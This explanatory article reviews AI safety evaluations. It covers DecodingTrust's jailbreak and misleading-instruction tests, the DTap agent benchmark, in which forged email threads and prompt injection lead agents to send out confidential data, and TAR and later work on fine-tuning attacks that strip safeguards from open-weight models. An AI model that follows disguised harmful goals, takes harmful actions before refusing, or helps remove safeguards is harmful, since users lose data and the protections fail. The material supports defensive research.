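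The wording of the question also affected whether the models leaked secrets. GPT-4 sometimes treated "Can you inform" as a request and began writing the message. When the team asked whether it was *appropriate* to tell the other person, neither model leaked anything in 100 tries for any phrase or secret. A test with only one wording could therefore have shown a serious privacy problem or none, depending on the wording chosen.

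### Why GPT-4 did worse when misled

Wang and colleagues' central finding was that GPT-4 was usually more trustworthy than GPT-3.5 on standard tests but more vulnerable to jailbreaks and misleading instructions. Li told AIhub that "GPT-4 is more vulnerable than GPT-3.5" and called this surprising and concerning. That statement is too strong because it omits the condition that the prompts were jailbreaks or misleading instructions.

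In the ethics test, GPT-4 was more accurate than GPT-3.5 on ordinary prompts but easier to mislead with jailbreaks. When the team asked whether various actions were wrong, without giving any examples, GPT-4 answered correctly 96.1% of the time and GPT-3.5 92.7%. The team then added jailbreaks, such as an instruction to prefer judging wrong actions as not wrong. GPT-4 judged 54.5% of the immoral actions not wrong, compared with 19.9% for GPT-3.5. The combined ethics scores, 77 for GPT-4 and 86 for GPT-3.5, hide GPT-4's higher accuracy without jailbreaks.

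DecodingTrust suggests that GPT-4 follows instructions more precisely than GPT-3.5, including harmful ones. Nobody outside OpenAI could check this against the training data, but one experiment comes close to testing it. The team asked the models whether short texts were positive or negative, and included a few examples in which the meaningless word "cf" appeared with the answer "positive". Test inputs containing "cf" then fooled GPT-3.5 17% of the time and GPT-4 11% of the time. When the team also stated the rule about "cf" in the task description, these rates rose to 35% for GPT-3.5 and 100% for GPT-4, and GPT-4 remained just as accurate on normal inputs.

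If this explanation is right, GPT-4 should have no special weakness against attacks that contain no instruction. The team found no such weakness when it tested the models on subtly altered text. GPT-4 was right 78% of the time and GPT-3.5 67%, and on a harder set of alterations the scores were 56% and 49%. This makes the explanation quite convincing for these two models, but two are too few to show that more obedient models are always easier to mislead.

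*Safetywashing* (2024) compared dozens of models and found that scores on many safety benchmarks correlate closely with general capability, so a developer could present ordinary gains in capability as progress in safety. This criticism seems to apply to parts of DecodingTrust, such as the tests of accuracy on moral questions or on Shakespearean English. It applies much less well to the tests with misleading instructions, because the more capable model did worse on them.

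### From one benchmark to many

The 2023 scores are now out of date. *From Interpretability to Control* (2026) describes benchmarks of this kind as snapshots of models at a single point in time. The tests themselves outlasted the scores, and in their conference slides, Wang and colleagues listed Amazon's model evaluation service, Anthropic and two US national laboratories under collaborations and integrations.

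Li's group also runs a safety leaderboard on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. It is listed on the group's page, AI-Secure, with a date of November 22, 2024. A public leaderboard makes models easy to compare, but it also gives developers a reason to train on the test. Wang and colleagues anticipated this and planned to keep newly generated prompts private. Developers may also collect the published prompts by accident when they gather training data from the web. For a model trained after June 2023, a good score on the public prompts is therefore much less informative than a bad one.

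Another successor, *Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong, Duan and colleagues, 2024), which Li co-wrote, tests models that developers have compressed to run on cheaper hardware. It compares quantization, which stores each of a model's numbers less precisely, with pruning, which removes some of them. Hong and colleagues found that a model stored at 4 bits per number kept the trustworthiness of the original, but that using 3 bits tended to reduce it significantly. Pruning half of the numbers also reduced trustworthiness significantly. Ordinary performance tests did not reveal these risks.

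Later work by others supports that warning. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) cites a study in which quantization changed 5–13.6% of answers from right to wrong or the reverse, while overall accuracy fell by less than 2%. In *Decomposed Trust*, another compression method generally improved resistance to adversarial inputs but weakened fairness and the protection of personal details in conversations. The average change across those perspectives could easily be near zero.

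*AIR-Bench 2024* addressed gaps in coverage. It found that 21 of its 45 broader risk categories had at most one existing benchmark. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) criticizes the benchmark for testing a model alone, with one message at a time. Many failures occur only in longer conversations or when the model has a tool it can misuse.

*MMDT* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to models that produce or interpret images. It tested their safety, hallucination (making things up), fairness, privacy, and robustness to adversarial and unfamiliar inputs. Again, no model was best in every area. Flux was the most accurate image generator in the hallucination tests, at 39.7%, but it also produced harmful images most often, 31% of the time.

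The most useful lesson from MMDT is that counting only refusals can make a model seem much less safe even when it doesn't produce more harmful output. When the team disguised harmful requests, for instance as fiction, the share that got past the filter of OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 3 rose from 50% to 95%, but the share of harmful images fell slightly, from 12% to 11%.

Privacy remained weak, with a new risk that models could infer where a photograph was taken. Given recent street photographs, GPT-4o named the right country 98% of the time, the right city 60% and the right ZIP code 27%. The models rarely refused to try.

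### Agents in 2026

The newest successor, *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), tests agents in more than 50 simulated versions of services such as Gmail, PayPal and Slack. An automated attacker tries to make an agent do harm, for example by planting a forged email thread in which the user seems to approve sending out confidential data. A program then checks whether the agent sent the data, which is more reliable than asking another language model to judge the conversation.

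The benchmark has 3,876 attack tasks and 2,806 ordinary ones. Attacks can be direct, where the user is the attacker, or indirect, where an outsider uses prompt injection while the agent works for an innocent user. Each agent consists of a model and a framework, the software that connects the model to its tools.

| Framework | Model | Indirect attacks that succeeded | Direct attacks that succeeded |
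|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-5.4 | 40.0% | 51.0% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-5.2 | 46.7% | 58.8% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-OSS-120B | 28.5% | 46.5% |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.2% | 26.9% |
| Google ADK | Gemini 3 Pro | 55.7% | 47.9% |
| OpenClaw | GPT-5.5 | 17.7% | 28.9% |
| OpenClaw | GPT-5.2 | 35.6% | 38.6% |
| OpenClaw | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 41.7% | 59.6% |

The weakness that DecodingTrust found in 2023 had clearly not gone away by May 2026. When Chen and colleagues stated the harmful goals plainly, almost all the agents refused. When the attacker disguised the same kinds of goals, the agents often carried them out. The paper calls Claude Code the most robust agent, although OpenClaw with GPT-5.5 did better against indirect attacks. (One of its comparisons covers only agents that completed at least 75% of ordinary tasks, which may be why.)

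These percentages do not measure how often attacks succeed in everyday use. The team kept attacks that had already worked on an agent running GPT-5.1, then tried them on the others. This selection probably makes models closely related to GPT-5.1 look worse. Nobody had adapted the attacks to Claude Code or Gemini, so an attacker who did could well succeed more often than the table shows.

In the table, GPT-5.2 was considerably safer in OpenClaw than in OpenAI's own framework. This supports Microsoft's earlier point that testing the model alone can't establish how safe a product is, and Li's view that the model is only part of the agent. Even in OpenClaw, though, more than a third of the attacks on GPT-5.2 succeeded.

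The agents' robustness was only weakly related to how well they did ordinary tasks. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest completion rate on these tasks, 87%, but was the most vulnerable to indirect attacks, while Claude Code completed 81% and was among the safest.

In the 2023 test with secrets, the GPT models sometimes answered "Yes" and only then added that it is generally wrong to gossip. Chen and colleagues found a very similar failure in agents in the OpenAI and Google frameworks. The agents frequently took a harmful action first and refused only when it was too late to stop it, probably because those frameworks send several tool calls at once.

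The paper concludes that instructions in an agent's prompt are not enough for strong protection, which needs external guardrails or limits built into the surrounding software. Li and several co-authors listed an affiliation with Virtue AI, which sold such guardrails. The team has published the platform as open source, so other researchers can check whether the results support that conclusion.

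## Attack tests of safeguards built into open-weight models

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave out an external guardrail, so the only protection that comes with the model is what its developer trained into the weights, and fine-tuning can remove that too. Mazeika (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, a short talk, said that Meta's Llama 2 resisted hostile prompts quite well. But people stripped out its safeguards with a couple of steps of fine-tuning, he thought within a week of its release. (A step is one small adjustment of the weights after the model has processed a batch of examples.)

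A tampering attack changes a model's weights. TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) is a method for training safeguards to survive such attacks. The paper that introduced it, *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024), has 15 authors. Rishub Tamirisa, Bhrugu Bharathi and Mantas Mazeika led the project. Dan Hendrycks, who like Mazeika works at the Center for AI Safety, advised on it and provided much of the computing power. Li is a co-author, and the paper credits her and Dawn Song with "high-level advising", so TAR is mostly the work of others.

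### How TAR trains a model

TAR adapts the older defense of training image classifiers on altered images, but its simulated attacker changes the model's weights instead of its input.

The first stage installs an ordinary safeguard. To restrict hazardous knowledge, the team trained the model to produce random-looking internal activity for text on dangerous subjects and its usual activity for other text. This safeguard doesn't survive tampering by itself, but it doesn't need to at this stage.

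The second stage repeats a cycle, 750 times in the hazardous-knowledge experiments. The team simulates attackers who fine-tune the current model for up to 64 steps, and measures how well the safeguard holds up at several points during the attacks. It then adjusts the pre-attack weights so that the safeguard would better withstand the same attacks while the model keeps its ordinary abilities. Calculating exactly how each pre-attack weight affects the result of 64 steps would take too much computing power, so the team works out which change would improve the safeguard in the attacked model and applies that change directly to the pre-attack weights.

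Written as a formula, the training looks for the weights θ that minimize

λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ); D_TR)] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ; D_retain).

Here attack(θ) means the weights after a simulated attack, and E is the average over the attacks used in training. L_TR is the tamper-resistance loss, which is low if the safeguard still works after the attack. The team measures it on D_TR, examples that the simulated attacker has not trained on. L_retain is the loss for retained ability, measured on ordinary text, D_retain. It rises if the model predicts that text badly or if the network's internal activity on the text differs from what it was before this stage.

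The two λ values set how much each part counts. In the final biosecurity experiments, raising λ_TR from 1 to 4 reduced accuracy on hazardous questions after attack from 39.9% to 35.2%, but also reduced accuracy on general questions from 62.5% to 54.7%.

The choice of L_TR matters a great deal. An attacker fine-tunes the model to lower a loss that measures how badly it predicts hazardous text. An earlier method defended against this by training the model to keep that loss high. When the TAR team tried this method, the model learned to make the loss rise sharply in the first few steps of the attack, but the loss then fell and the attack succeeded.

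TAR instead maximizes entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its predictions over the roughly 128,000 word pieces it can produce. At the maximum, ln(128,256) or about 11.76, every word piece is equally likely to come next. With this loss, the simulated attackers eventually made no progress at any point in their 64 steps. Maximum entropy would be a poor goal for refusals, because a refusal has to be a sensible sentence, so the team trained those with a loss that is low when the attacked model still prefers a refusal to a harmful answer.

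### The 2024 results

The team applied TAR to Llama 3 8B Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. It measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity. The questions test expert knowledge that is closely related to hazardous knowledge but not itself hazardous. Each has four options, so random guessing scores 25% on average.

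Tamirisa and colleagues then ran up to 28 fine-tuning attacks on each model. Most lasted 1,000 steps and some lasted 5,000, far longer than the 64-step attacks used in training. The table gives average accuracy on the restricted subject after the attacks, and accuracy on general questions unrelated to it.

| Subject | No safeguard | TAR before attack | TAR after attack | Best other method after attack | General questions, without and with TAR |
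|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 24.0% | 31.3% | 57.2% | 67.3%, 54.9% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 29.2% | 27.6% | 42.3% | 68.2%, 57.9% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 26.3% | 29.5% | 39.4% | 68.2%, 55.8% |

On average, TAR kept the model's accuracy close to guessing after attacks that defeated the other methods, but it lowered general accuracy by 10 to 12 points. Guessing also scores 25% on the general questions, so TAR removed roughly a quarter of the model's general accuracy above that level.

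The refusal results were much weaker. The team used HarmBench, a set of harmful requests and jailbreaks that Li also helped to create. TAR gave a small advantage after five fine-tuning attacks, when the jailbreaks worked 63.9% of the time on the TAR model and 72.5% on the ordinary Llama model. But before any tampering, the TAR model was easier to jailbreak than ordinary Llama, with success rates of 31.4% and 14.7%. TAR also lowered the model's score for conversation from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

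### Corrections to the paper

On October 14, 2024, the team disclosed on its code page, *tamper-resistance* (2024), that the data meant to preserve the model's ordinary abilities was contaminated, and that it had trained a new biosecurity model on clean data. The 2025 conference version by Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues explains that the contaminated data contained a significant amount of the material the model was supposed to forget. The contamination had left a weakness that someone could exploit through prompts alone, which the new model no longer had.

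The team also found that a software fault had made its test attacks more similar to its training attacks than intended. After the team corrected the fault, the protection was consistent across runs for attacks of up to 500 fine-tuning steps but varied at 1,000. The 2024 abstract said that attackers could not remove the safeguards "even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning", which the final abstract changes to "hundreds". The final abstract also no longer calls tamper resistance "a tractable problem" and says only that progress on it is possible.

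The final version reports up to 26 attacks of 500 steps each. Average accuracy after attack was 35.2% for biosecurity, 27.1% for chemical security and 28.6% for cybersecurity, still far lower than with the other methods. But the biosecurity results varied widely. Eighteen of the 26 attacks left accuracy at 30% or below, while six raised it above 50%. The most successful reached 68%, close to the unprotected model's 70.5%. An attacker can choose the most successful attack, so the 68% matters more for security than the 35.2% average. TAR did better on the other two subjects, where no attack raised accuracy above 38%.

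TAR provides no certificate, so the evidence for it is only as good as the attacks that people have tried.

### Independent tests

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., 2025), researchers at Princeton and Google tested TAR's released biosecurity models and one other defense. They used only the kind of attack that each defense was meant to resist. The protection often failed when they made small changes to the test conditions, and sometimes when they just repeated a test. In the worst runs, the TAR model recovered most of the hazardous knowledge that the safeguard was supposed to have removed. The researchers concluded that this knowledge had probably been in the model all along.

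They also found drawbacks that the original tests had missed. The retrained model had become overly sensitive to harmless biology questions, and TAR noticeably reduced ability across a wider range of tasks.

Qi and colleagues recommend that developers make narrower claims, and compare these to safe ratings. One common rating means a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of ordinary burglary tools for 15 minutes. This is useful to buyers, who don't take it to mean that the safe is impossible to open. A claim about a model could likewise state which kinds of tampering it covers and how much effort the attacker is allowed, which is very close to Li's advice in 2023.

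The TAR paper described an attacker who fine-tunes the model on a limited computing budget, but its 28 attacks covered too little of what such an attacker could do. Most of them were the same method with different settings. Qi and colleagues therefore want testers to design attacks for the particular defense, repeat them, and emphasize the worst result over the average.

### Whether raising the attacker's cost is enough

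Tamirisa and colleagues, who developed TAR, write that tamper resistance makes attacks take more effort at first but that attackers can eventually get around it. The team considers it a supplement to other protections, partly because nobody can take back an open-weight model after its release.

There is a reasonable case for a partial defense. Mazeika pointed out that open models spread the benefits of AI, reduce the concentration of power and make academic safety research possible. If a novice can remove any available safeguard in minutes, the argument for not releasing open models at all grows stronger as they become more dangerous. A safeguard that takes skill and money to remove would make the choice between releasing and withholding them less stark. The TAR paper also argues that US developers have a legal duty to take reasonable care against foreseeable harm, and may become liable if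 anyone can easily turn their models to harmful use. Qi and colleagues accept that such defenses may raise attackers' costs in some cases.

The weak point of this argument is that only the first attacker has to pay to remove a safeguard. Once that attacker posts the altered model online, everyone else can download it for free. A higher cost can delay this, and may prevent it for models that few people care to attack, but it probably won't keep a popular model safe for long. The forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* adds that if attackers have an AI model that can help with the engineering, tamper resistance largely comes down to how much they have to spend.

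The evidence for these safeguards is stronger when the people fine-tuning a model mean no harm. Companies routinely fine-tune open models on their own data, which can weaken safeguards by accident. When the TAR team fine-tuned its biosecurity model on economics texts, accuracy on economics questions rose from 59.7% to 64.7%, while accuracy on the hazardous questions rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. However, a company whose data happens to include restricted material may end up with a model that performs badly at everything.

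### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

TAR is meant to block access to knowledge that a model already has, but a developer can instead prevent the model from learning it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data from which they had removed texts related to biological threats.

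O'Brien and colleagues' filter first searched every document for a list of suspicious terms. In one version, it removed every document with at least two, about 8% of the main training data. In another, a small classifier checked the flagged documents in the final phase of training and restored the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, and they found no loss of ability outside biology.

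The filtered models still had little of the hazardous knowledge after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens (word pieces) of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as the comparison safeguards could withstand. A likely reason is that an attacker has to teach a filtered model the subject, but only has to restore access to knowledge that the other safeguards suppress.

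O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of that comparison as "computationally expensive and delicate", and cited earlier findings that it held up poorly against fine-tuning and damaged the model's fluency. The two papers also used different models, data and batch sizes, so withstanding 10,000 steps rather than TAR's 500 does not make filtering exactly 20 times stronger. Filtering still looks clearly better for hazardous knowledge, since it lasted longer under attack and reduced general ability much less. But 10,000 steps is a modest effort for a well-funded group, as each of these attacks took about 17 hours on two high-end chips.

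Developers have to filter data before training, so filtering can't fix an existing model or cover a danger recognized later. It also works better for removing knowledge than for preventing behavior such as threats or abuse, which a model can produce without specialist facts. A filtered model can still use hazardous information supplied in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues included a scientific abstract containing the answer, the filtered models answered well. They note that anyone who can find such a document could read it without a model's help. That is true, but a model might help a novice understand it. Adding a second safeguard after training reduced this problem, but no combination they tried withstood tampering combined with supplied documents.

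### Results from 2026

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) introduced *TamperBench*, a common test for the field. They ran nine kinds of tampering against 21 open-weight models, five of which had added defenses, and searched for the most effective settings for each attack. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general ability. This condition matters for TAR because Tamirisa and colleagues had found that when their safeguard survived an attack, the model's general ability was usually low afterwards, which could itself explain why the model failed questions about weapons.

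TamperBench rates harmful answers from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more detailed and convincing help. In the worst case, all 21 models scored above 0.74. A Llama model defended with TAR had a worst-case score 0.12 lower than the same model without a defense, one of the few improvements from any defense. But before any attack, the TAR model scored only about 0.18 on general ability, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. Part of the drop came from answers in the wrong format, and most of the rest from wrong answers. When Hossain and colleagues applied TAR to three models themselves, it reduced the average harm score on one from 0.85 to 0.79 and had no effect on the other two.

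These results are discouraging for defenses added after pretraining, although they concern refusals, where TAR had been weakest in its own tests, and TamperBench did not test filtered models. Hossain and colleagues cite a review that found that developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while outside testers find that the best defenses last several hundred. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) examines why defenses against malicious fine-tuning erode under continued training. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that resisting fine-tuning is an incomplete goal, because people who run a model themselves may be able to get around its safeguards without retraining it.

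The most encouraging results in TamperBench came from much weaker attacks, limited to 64 steps and 2% harmful data. After the team tuned the defenses for these conditions, a version of TAR reduced the harm score on Llama 3 8B Instruct from 0.39 to 0.22. Another defense, Booster, reduced it from 0.56 to 0.07 on a model from Alibaba. Such defenses could protect a company that fine-tunes a model on data containing a little harmful material. Against full-strength attacks, harm scores with the same tuned defenses were 0.82 or higher.
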